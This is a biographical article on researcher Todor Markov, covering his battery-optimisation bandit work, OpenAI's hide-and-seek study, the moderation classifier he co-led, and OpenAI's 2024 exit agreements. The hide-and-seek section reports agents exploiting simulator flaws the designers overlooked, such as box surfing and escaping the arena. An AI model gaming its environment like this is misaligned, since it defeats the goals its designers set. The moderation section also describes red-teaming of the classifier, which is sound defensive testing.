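# Todor Markov: research at OpenAI, the move to Anthropic and the court declaration against Sam Altman

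## Stanford research and early work at OpenAI, to 2020

Todor Markov is a machine-learning researcher who did battery research at Stanford University before working at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and later moved to Anthropic, a competing AI company. At OpenAI, Markov was lead author of a 2022 paper on the company's system for detecting harmful text. Markov became more widely known in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov added a three-page declaration, made under penalty of perjury, that called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

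### Bandits with late results

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of choosing among options whose payoffs one can learn only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, each with an unknown average payout, and each pull of an arm gives one noisy reading of that average. Often the gambler's aim is to win as much as possible along the way. In the variant called best-arm identification, the aim is to name the best machine with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent, in as few pulls as possible, regardless of winnings during the search. This suits laboratory work such as comparing ways to charge a battery, where an engineer does not mind ruining some cells if the method picked at the end is the right one.

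In *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (2018), Grover, Markov and colleagues studied a case that the standard model leaves out, in which a single pull can take months. Measuring how long a battery lasts under a given charging policy requires charging and discharging a cell until its capacity falls to 80 per cent of the original. Meanwhile, instruments can read the cell's voltage, temperature and internal resistance, which help predict its lifetime. The researchers sought to use these readings without losing the guarantee that the final answer is probably right. Markov is the second of eleven authors, after Aditya Grover, who is identified as primary author in a note on the first page.

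Their method is a race that starts with every option in a pool. For each option, the algorithm tracks the average result so far, μ̂, and a margin of error, C, chosen so that the true average very probably lies between μ̂ − C and μ̂ + C. In a search for a single winner, an option wins once the bottom of its interval is above the top of every other option's, and drops out once the top of its interval is below the bottom of any other option's. The next trial always goes to the option in the pool with the fewest completed trials, and the race ends when the pool is empty.

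The margin after τ trials is

C = σ √[ (a · log(log_c τ + 1) + b) / τ ]

where σ measures the noise in a single result and a, b and c are constants that fix the confidence level. Apart from the logarithms this is the familiar rule that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The logarithms are the price of checking the data continually. A textbook confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, whereas this one, which rests on a result in probability theory called the law of the iterated logarithm, stays valid at whatever moment the algorithm checks.

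When a policy has F − 1 finished trials and trial F is still running, an algorithm that waits for final results can use only the finished ones. Grover and colleagues instead treat the average of the running trial's interim readings as a provisional result and include it in the overall average. The margin of error is then the usual margin for F results plus 1/F of the margin for the interim readings. With one trial finished and another running, for example, the estimate uses two results instead of one, but its margin includes half the margin for the interim readings. At each step the algorithm calculates the margin with and without the interim readings and uses whichever is smaller, so it ignores readings that are too noisy to help. When a trial finishes, its final result replaces the provisional one. If a policy is eliminated during a trial, the algorithm abandons that trial and saves the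 remaining time.

Interim readings can also be consistently too high or too low. The researchers estimate this bias by comparing interim readings with final outcomes in completed trials, and widen the margin to allow for error in the correction. This requires at least one completed trial.

They prove that the algorithm for unbiased readings identifies the right options with at least the chosen probability, as long as every delay is limited. They have no comparable proof that it saves time, so they support that claim with experiments. In the worst case, the interim readings contain no information and the method is no faster than waiting.

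For the battery test they looked for the best of 40 charging policies. A battery simulator supplied the lifetimes, the variation between cells and the delays. They assumed that a lifetime predictor existed, though they had not yet built one into the experiment, and varied how noisy it was. A precise predictor cut the number of experiments by up to 35 per cent, and the savings shrank as the predictor got worse. The average savings were modest, at 15.6 per cent when the method ran one test at a time and 20.7 per cent when it ran tests in parallel.

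The method did much better in a different application. The team searched 32 settings of CPLEX, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, on a set of problems derived from planning a wildlife corridor for grizzly bears. While CPLEX runs, it reports upper and lower bounds that close in on the answer. These bounds are good interim readings, and a simple model trained on 500 of the problems used them to forecast the final result. The savings were 80.8 per cent in sequence and 87.6 per cent in parallel. The method's usefulness evidently depends on how informative the early readings are, so the next step for batteries was to find a good early reading.

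### Real batteries, and a patent

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (*Nature*, 2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues used both a working predictor and real cells. They wanted to charge a lithium-ion battery from empty to 80 per cent in ten minutes while wearing it out as slowly as possible. Each protocol applies one current up to 20 per cent of capacity, a second up to 40, a third up to 60 and a fourth up to 80. An experimenter can choose the first three currents, and the ten-minute limit then fixes the fourth. This gives 224 protocols within the permitted range of currents.

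The predictor was a linear model trained on 41 batteries that earlier experiments had run to failure. It estimated a battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, which take about four days.

The search algorithm built on the 2018 work but replaced the race with a fixed budget of four rounds of 48 batteries each. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar protocols have similar lifetimes, so testing one protocol also updated the estimates for others like it. The model gave each protocol an expected lifetime μ and an uncertainty σ, and each round tested the 48 protocols with the highest μ + βσ. A larger β favours protocols with more uncertain lifetimes. The team halved β after every round, so the search began broadly and then concentrated on the protocols that looked best. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Markov, Grover, Bryan Cheong and Stefano Ermon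 developed this algorithm and built the early predictions into the loop.

Under such fast charging, a cell lasts about 40 days. Testing all 224 protocols three times each on a machine that holds 48 batteries would take 14 batches, or 560 days. The closed loop took 16 days, so it was 35 times as fast. Stopping each test after four days instead of 40 gives a factor of ten, and running 192 tests instead of 672 gives the remaining 3.5. The larger share of the gain thus comes from the predictor, for which Peter Attia and Kristen Severson did the modelling, and the rest from the choice of what to test. The algorithm never tried 117 of the 224 protocols.

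Because the search skipped more than half the candidates, the team checked its estimates by cycling five batteries to failure on each of nine protocols. The predictor tended to overestimate lifetimes, probably because these cells had aged longer in storage, but the ranking held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). Batteries charged with the loop's three top-ranked protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, against 728 for protocols modelled on the battery literature. In this small comparison, picking protocols at random did about as well as the guided search when there were few tests, but the guided search did better with more.

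The winning protocols were also surprising because they kept the current almost constant. Battery researchers usually recommend starting with a high current and tapering off, to stop lithium metal from plating the electrode. Attia and colleagues speculate that heat damaged these cells more than plating did, and they caution that the best protocol would differ with another battery chemistry, temperature or charging time.

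Stanford sought a patent on the method in October 2018, well before the *Nature* paper came out. Stanford University's *Autonomous Screening and Optimization of Battery Formation and Cycling Procedures*, a page for prospective licensees, lists the issued US patent, number 10,992,156, and six inventors: William Chueh, Attia, Ermon, Grover, Markov and Nicholas Perkins. The page offers the technology for fast charging, for the first cycles that condition a new battery and for monitoring battery health, and describes it as a proof of concept. It also advertises a gain of "up to two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold, well above the 35-fold gain in the experiment. Stanford University's *New machine learning method could supercharge battery development for EVs*, from the university's news office, also rounds up, giving the 560 days, about a year and a half, as "almost two years".

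That article names Todor M. Markov as a Stanford co-author, and the *Nature* paper lists him in the Department of Computer Science. Neither mentions a degree or indicates whether he was a student.

Identifying this Stanford author as the OpenAI researcher is a fairly safe inference. The name is uncommon, the researcher's X handle (@todor_m_markov) has the same middle initial, and the dates follow on from each other. Rankless' *Todor Markov*, an automatically compiled profile, attributes the battery, game-playing and content-moderation papers to one person, but such an index can merge two people who share a name. ML Anthology's *Markov, Todor* lists only the two OpenAI papers.

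### The OpenAI that Markov joined

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2025), Musk helped Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launch it, sat on its board and pledged $1 billion in donations.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power. As Goldman summarises it, the document also committed OpenAI to put safety research first and to avoid a race in which developers cut corners. To avoid such a race, OpenAI undertakes to stop competing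 with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives outsiders and employees no way to enforce these commitments.

Research on large models had become expensive, and a year later, in 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. The company could take money from investors and give its staff a financial stake. Returns above a cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the whole organization.

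Markov joined OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, but the public record has no exact date. The twelve former employees in the Musk case, including Markov, worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. By 2019 he had an OpenAI address on a research paper.

### Hide-and-seek

That paper, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for good outcomes. A persistent difficulty is that someone has to specify the reward, and a system has nothing left to learn once it has mastered its task. The researchers wanted to see whether competition could keep supplying new tasks. If one team finds a winning strategy, the other has a new problem to solve, and its solution creates a new problem for the first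 team. The researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum.

The game takes place in a simulated physical space with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Players can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns any reward during this period. After that, each hider receives +1 for every step when the whole team is out of sight and −1 for every step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Players who stray too far outside the arena lose 10 points. Players receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

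Six strategies appeared one after another as the players trained against copies of themselves:

| Stage | Team | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | Move a ramp to the fort and climb over | About 100 million |
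| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building | No figure given |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. Box surfing was possible because the simulation let a player apply a force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, grip it and move it along. Other unexpected behavior included hiders leaving the arena behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem with building such environments, since the players found flaws the designers had overlooked.

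In the run that the team used to measure how much training was needed, the players took 34 hours and 132.3 million games to reach ramp defence with the standard settings. When the team cut the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the model, to a quarter or less of the standard, the players never got that far. Reducing the random variation in the arena also led to fewer stages. The sequence is therefore a real effect of competition, but it depended on particular conditions and an enormous amount of practice.

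The usual alternative at the time was intrinsic motivation, which rewards a player for novelty rather than winning. In its simplest form, the program counts how often each situation has occurred and gives a larger reward for rare ones. This worked in the hide-and-seek arena when the count covered only the positions of the boxes. When it covered everything a player could observe, the players moved the boxes far less. The team also tried random network distillation, which was designed for such complex observations and did slightly better than counting. Markov helped Yi Wu with this baseline, according to the contribution note on the paper's first page.

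The same note credits Markov with a larger piece of the evaluation. The team devised five tests in the same simulated world to find out whether the players had learned anything they could use elsewhere, which videos of their forts and ramps could not show. Three test memory: keeping track of boxes that have slid out of sight behind a wall, locking a box and returning to the starting point, and locking four boxes in an order that the player has to discover. Markov created the other two, which test how players handle objects. In one, the player has to put boxes on marked target sites, and in the other it has to build a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers compared players trained on hide-and-seek with players that started from scratch and players first trained on the counting reward.

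Hide-and-seek players came out slightly ahead on three of the five tests: the two locking tests and placing boxes on targets. They did slightly worse than players trained on novelty at counting hidden boxes. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as players that started from scratch but took slightly longer, even though the hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

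Baker and colleagues think that the skills were entangled with the game in which the players learned them. They suggest that earlier training helped, where it did, because the players could reuse a way of perceiving the scene, and that reusing an actual skill is much harder. They offer this as a conjecture, and most of the comparisons rest on only three training runs (six for the box-placing test), so the small differences are weak evidence. The conjecture does fit the results from players saved at each of the six stages. Their performance on the memory tests that involve finding one's way improved as training went on, while performance on Markov's two tests bore no relation to the stage. OpenAI's public account of the project also acknowledged that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve either performance or learning speed on the tests.

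OpenAI released the environments and tests as open source, and Markov prepared the code. The paper appeared in 2020 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

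## Building OpenAI's content-moderation system, 2021 to 2024

After the hide-and-seek work, Markov worked on content moderation. OpenAI sells access to its language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive text back. Users could therefore enter any text, and the models' replies could appear in other companies' products. OpenAI needed to detect material that its policies forbid in both the inputs and the outputs. Some customers needed this too, because they ran educational services or wanted to protect a brand.

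OpenAI's solution was a content classifier, a model that scores text for each kind of unwanted material. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they built it. OpenAI released the paper in August 2022, and it appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2023. Markov is the first of eight authors and one of three equal contributors, with Chong Zhang and Lilian Weng. The paper gives no further detail about individual contributions. Another co-author, Steven Adler, joined Markov in the 2025 court filing.

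Existing classifiers were unsuitable because most covered a single kind of abuse and had been trained largely on short posts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia. Customers' texts were usually much longer and often included several examples showing the model what to do. The worst material was also very rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats, so a person would have to read almost 6,000 prompts on average to find one threat.

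### Categories and labels

The system has five top-level categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three are graded by severity. Within hate, for example, threats and calls for violence against a group rank above derogatory stereotypes. Other grades cover acceptable text on the same subject, such as a neutral mention of someone's ethnicity or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. The classifier produces eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

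Outside contractors labelled the training texts. When instructions were vague, the contractors relied on personal judgement, and their inconsistent labels gave the model conflicting examples to learn from. The researchers therefore held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions with more examples.

For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten texts that contractors had marked as violations and ten to which the model gave a more than 50 per cent chance of being violations. From these they calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a contractor both avoids false alarms and catches most real cases. They did not rely on how often contractors and auditors agreed, because that measure is almost useless for rare material. Only 0.17 per cent of randomly chosen texts were hateful, so a contractor who never marked anything as hateful would agree with the auditor more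 than 99.8 per cent of the time.

To find labelling errors that still got through, the team periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged every text where the model and the label disagreed, then audited a random sample. If more than 30 per cent of the sample was mislabelled, contractors relabelled all the flagged texts.

### Choosing what to label

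Labeling examples takes people's time, so the researchers used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples that people label next. The researchers on the Stanford battery project had likewise used a model to decide how to spend machine time on tests.

The team drew a large random batch of customer traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest classifier. They then selected texts in three parallel ways:

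- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic
- from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, to find likely violations
- from texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

Finally, they weighted each group of text in the mixture by the square root of its size, so that common types did not crowd out rare ones. A group 100 times as large as another counted for only ten times as much.

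To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of training. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 customer texts, and the team chose about 2,000 for labelling. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random selection. The last two columns below convert the researchers' percentages into expected cases per 2,000 labels.

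| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Cases per 2,000, random | Cases per 2,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 5 | 48 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
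| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 | 85 |

The difference between random selection and active learning is clearest for hateful threats. A round of 2,000 randomly selected texts would often contain none, while active learning would supply about 13. Finding 13 at random would take roughly 45,000 labels. Markov and colleagues report that active learning found 22 times as many, but the 0.03 per cent rate for random selection is rounded, so the true multiple could be from about 19 to 27. The classifier also improved more in every category when it was trained on texts chosen by active learning.

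### Synthetic data

Active learning needs a working classifier to start from, but the team could find hardly any public data on self-harm and graphic violence to train one. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to write the first examples. To vary the results, they randomly filled in a template with details such as the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and a word that had to appear. Later, for categories that remained scarce, they showed GPT-3 real violations and had it write similar ones, which people checked and labelled.

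Early versions of the classifier were highly confident that the phrase "black women" was hateful. To correct this bias, the researchers wrote another set of examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The model could then learn that insulting adjectives and the names of groups are hateful only in combination.

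Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. Random guessing scores only about as high as the share of violations in the test, so 0.4 can be a respectable result for a rare category.

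The classifier got worse when the team generated twice as many synthetic text examples as they had real labelled ones and assumed that each had turned out as the prompt intended.

### Adapting public data to customer traffic

Early in the project, the researchers had labels for public texts but not for customer texts, so they used domain-adversarial training to help the classifier work on both. The classifier converts each text into a list of numbers and calculates its eight scores from that list. During training, a second network, called a critic, learns to predict from the same list whether a text is public or from a customer. The classifier learns to score texts correctly while making the critic's task harder. This encourages it to use features that mean the same thing in a tweet as in a long prompt, rather than quirks of one source. Training the critic requires only the source of each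 text, so the team could use 100,000 customer texts without labelling them.

The researchers tested this at three stages of the project. They began with about 90,000 public texts, then added the 69,000 curated synthetic ones and finally 60,000 labelled customer texts. Each cell below gives the AUPRC on customer traffic, first without and then with domain-adversarial training, averaged over three training runs.

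| Category | Public texts | Plus synthetic texts | Plus labelled customer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 / 0.491 | 0.551 / 0.476 | 0.843 / 0.818 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 / 0.643 | 0.570 / 0.577 | 0.851 / 0.854 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 / 0.281 | 0.086 / 0.296 | 0.621 / 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 / 0.453 | 0.093 / 0.507 | 0.443 / 0.533 |

Domain-adversarial training helped a great deal when the team had only public labels, but it helped much less once they had labels from customers, and eventually made detection of hate slightly worse. The synthetic texts improved detection of hate but made detection of graphic violence worse unless the team also used adversarial training. Real labelled traffic improved detection of both hate and self-harm the most. This limits how far others can copy the method, because only a company with many customers has such traffic.

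### Looking for mistakes

The model sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful in itself. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of which were hateful. To find more cases like this, the researchers deleted words from flagged training texts for as long as the model's score stayed at 0.8 or above. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. They judged about 97 per cent of the remaining fragments to be unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation, long passages that the model had apparently memorised, and pieces of deliberately misspelled words.

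Before each release, staff also red-teamed the classifier, deliberately trying to make it fail. They found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. The classifier also gave high hate and violence scores to harmless sentences containing the word "black", such as one about disliking black cats. The team wrote new examples to correct these faults and changed the mix of training texts.

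### Comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. They could match some categories only approximately, and asterisks in the table mark those scores.

| Test data | Label | Perspective AUPRC | OpenAI AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set | Sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
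| | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| | Harassment | 0.390* | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw comments | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| | Offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
| Stormfront (white-supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |
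| Reddit | Sexual | 0.896* | 0.942* |

OpenAI's classifier won every test on its own data, and Perspective won four of the five tests on Jigsaw's. In both cases, the data used definitions closer to the winner's own. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. OpenAI has no such category, so the researchers used its harassment score instead. Someone can be rude enough to end a conversation without harassing anyone, so OpenAI's classifier scores lower because of a distinction OpenAI drew on purpose. Perspective has a similar disadvantage on violence, because it looks for threats while OpenAI also counts graphic descriptions. A company choosing a classifier therefore needs to check whether its categories match the company's own rules before comparing scores.

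The hate-speech tests on TweetEval and Stormfront are the fairest, since the categories match well and OpenAI had trained on neither dataset. Its classifier narrowly won both, though the Stormfront test has only 478 texts. For privacy and legal reasons, the team could not publish a test set of customer traffic, so outsiders could not check how well the system worked on the texts it was built to moderate.

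The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully remove bias. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" the sexual one. A filter with that fault may block people for discussing their own lives. Only about 5 per cent of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested performance in those languages. Much of the data came from an American context, and the categories reflect it. People from different backgrounds also disagree about what is hateful, and deciding by majority vote can discard the view of the group under attack.

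### The Moderation endpoint and its successors

OpenAI released the classifier to outside developers on 10 August 2022 as the Moderation endpoint, to which their software could send text and receive scores. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that it was free for checking text from OpenAI's API, but OpenAI did not yet support its use on other traffic. Inworld, an early user that makes AI characters, used the endpoint to keep their conversation suitable for its audiences. OpenAI left out the harassment category at first because it still needed work. The company also published a labelled test set for others to use.

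The 2022 classifier learned its categories from labelled examples, so changing the policy required new labels and retraining. A year later OpenAI proposed giving the written policy directly to GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), experts label a small set of texts, GPT-4 labels the same texts from the policy, and the experts clarify the policy's wording wherever the labels differ. OpenAI said this cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found GPT-4 better than lightly trained human moderators but worse than experienced ones.

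In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the model behind the endpoint with omni-moderation, which builds on GPT-4o and can check images as well as text. The new model also addresses the old one's weakness in languages other than English. In a test of 40 languages, it scored 42 per cent higher than its predecessor and improved in 98 per cent of them, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It also added two categories for advice on committing crimes.

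In late November 2026, the endpoint was still free and used omni-moderation, and OpenAI's developer guide listed 13 categories. Developers can now also get the scores with a reply from a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. In the guide, OpenAI advises them not to block text automatically based on a score, since even a polite refusal can trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject.

OpenAI now combines both approaches in its own products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a small, fast classifier like those behind the endpoint first picks out texts relevant to fields such as biology and self-harm. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then checks them against a detailed set of categories. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total compute.

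OpenAI released a version of this reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download and use with their own policy. On the dataset from the 2022 paper, both sizes of the model reached an F1 score of 82.9 per cent, against 79.8 per cent for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives no score for a conventional classifier on that test, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy. The laborious approach of 2022 is therefore still useful, especially where speed matters or the risk is complex.

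In *CoPE*, Samidh Chakrabarti, Dave Willner and colleagues (2025) compare eleven moderation tools available to developers, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and Mistral's moderation service. They count only three that were designed to let users supply a written policy. They argue that fixed categories cannot suit platforms with different rules, since one site may ban what another encourages. Chakrabarti and Willner have an interest in that conclusion because they work for Zentropi, which makes a competing model that applies written policies. However, OpenAI's own change of approach supports it.

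Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the API the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research and warn that whole fields had come to depend on one company's tool.

### Markov's work on GPT-4

Markov discussed this work on a podcast with Willner, who was then OpenAI's head of trust and safety. The episode's page, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, describes Markov as a deep-learning researcher who builds content-moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also lists a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in statistics, both from Stanford, which strengthens the case that the battery researcher and the OpenAI researcher are the same person. In Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, guest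 host Sahar Massachi recalled that the team's concerns ranged from the long-term behaviour of AI to stopping the image generator DALL-E from producing nudity on the day of its launch.

The credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) name Markov in five groups:

- data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training
- model safety
- safety and policy evaluations
- adversarial testing by OpenAI staff
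- the system card, OpenAI's public account of the model's risks, and analysis of its wider effects

Markov is not among the core contributors or named leads. The lists are alphabetical and do not describe individual tasks, so he cannot be credited with a particular result on the basis of them. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, but many people worked on that improvement.

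OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) credits Markov with work on evaluation data and safety systems research for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. OpenAI also thanked him in its August 2023 post on moderation with GPT-4, though he was not an author. OpenAI did not mention him in its September 2024 announcement of omni-moderation, the successor to the classifier he had helped build.

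## OpenAI's exit agreements and the move to Anthropic in 2024

According to Futurism, Markov learned in 2024 that OpenAI made departing employees give up the right to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms on the news site Vox on 17 May. Within a week, OpenAI's leaders had apologised, Piper had published documents with the leaders' signatures, and the company had dropped the terms. Markov later accused Altman of lying to employees about these agreements.

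The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements followed the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike in the week of 13 May. The two led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Sutskever wrote a conventional farewell, while Leike at first posted only "I resigned". Other former employees kept quiet, and outsiders began to guess at what had gone wrong. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed the silence to agreements former employees had signed never to criticise the company.

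### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's staff often receive most of their expected pay as equity. It vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule in their contracts, and employees tended to think of vested equity like salary already paid. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in May 2024, so one person's equity could be worth millions of dollars.

The exit agreement barred the signer from ever criticising OpenAI, and from disclosing the agreement or even admitting it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

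A contract normally requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration. In the agreement that Vox published on 22 May, OpenAI agreed to let departing employees keep equity that had already vested. They therefore got nothing new for signing and could lose most of what they had earned if they refused. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

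The threat depended on several documents, which different executives had signed:

| Document | Relevant terms | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The leaver must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| Exit agreement | The leaver may never criticise OpenAI or reveal the agreement, and keeps vested equity in return | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
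| Incorporation documents of the company that holds staff equity | Vested equity disappears if the leaver does not sign a general release within 60 days. The company can also cancel the equity of anyone it dismisses, and can choose who may sell | Sam Altman, chief executive, on 10 April 2023 |

A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over past events. Under OpenAI's exit papers, an employee willing to make that promise also had to agree not to criticize the company.

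In practice people had less time than the 60 days in the letter. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity". With little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, most people signed.

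When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would be excluded from future tender offers, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase employees' equity. Because OpenAI is a private company, its employees cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange, so he would still own his but might have no way to sell it. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

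Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so the public had not noticed it for about five years. People who had signed could not warn their colleagues, and the remaining staff had little reason to see exit papers. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from 30 May 2024, hundreds of former employees could not criticise the company, and many current employees did not know this.

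Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined Markov in the court filing, left without signing the exit agreement. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he confirmed publicly that he had given up what was probably a huge sum. OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts could be true if Kokotajlo left expecting to lose his equity and the company never formally cancelled it. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

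### What Altman knew

OpenAI first responded after Piper's article appeared. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources regarded this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it. He took responsibility and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

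Altman also told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, according to Futurism's account of Markov's declaration. Futurism says the meeting took place shortly before Vox published the leaked documents on 22 May. It also reports that employees signed the agreements early in their time at OpenAI, but this conflicts with the documents, which were exit papers.

Kwon gave staff a similar explanation in an internal message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. Yet he had signed the separation letter, which plainly stated that people had to sign a release to keep their vested units, and it is hard to see how he could have read it and missed the threat.

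The evidence about Altman is less direct. He did not sign the separation letter or the exit agreement that Vox described, but he signed the incorporation documents thirteen months before his apology, and his were the only signatures on the page. Those documents made vested equity depend on a signed release, which is close to the provision he said he had not known about. His denial can still be true if he signed without reading the clauses, had forgotten them, or meant that he did not know staff were using them to pressure people, though none of these would reflect well on a chief executive.

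Vox's description of the incorporation documents also mentions only a general release, not a ban on criticism. Someone could have read them closely and known that equity was at stake without knowing that the release came with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature is therefore stronger evidence that he knew about the threat to equity than that he knew about the agreements it enforced, and Markov's accusation concerns his knowledge of the agreements. Settling that question would take something like an email or a witness showing that a colleague had told Altman what people were signing, and the published documents include no such evidence.

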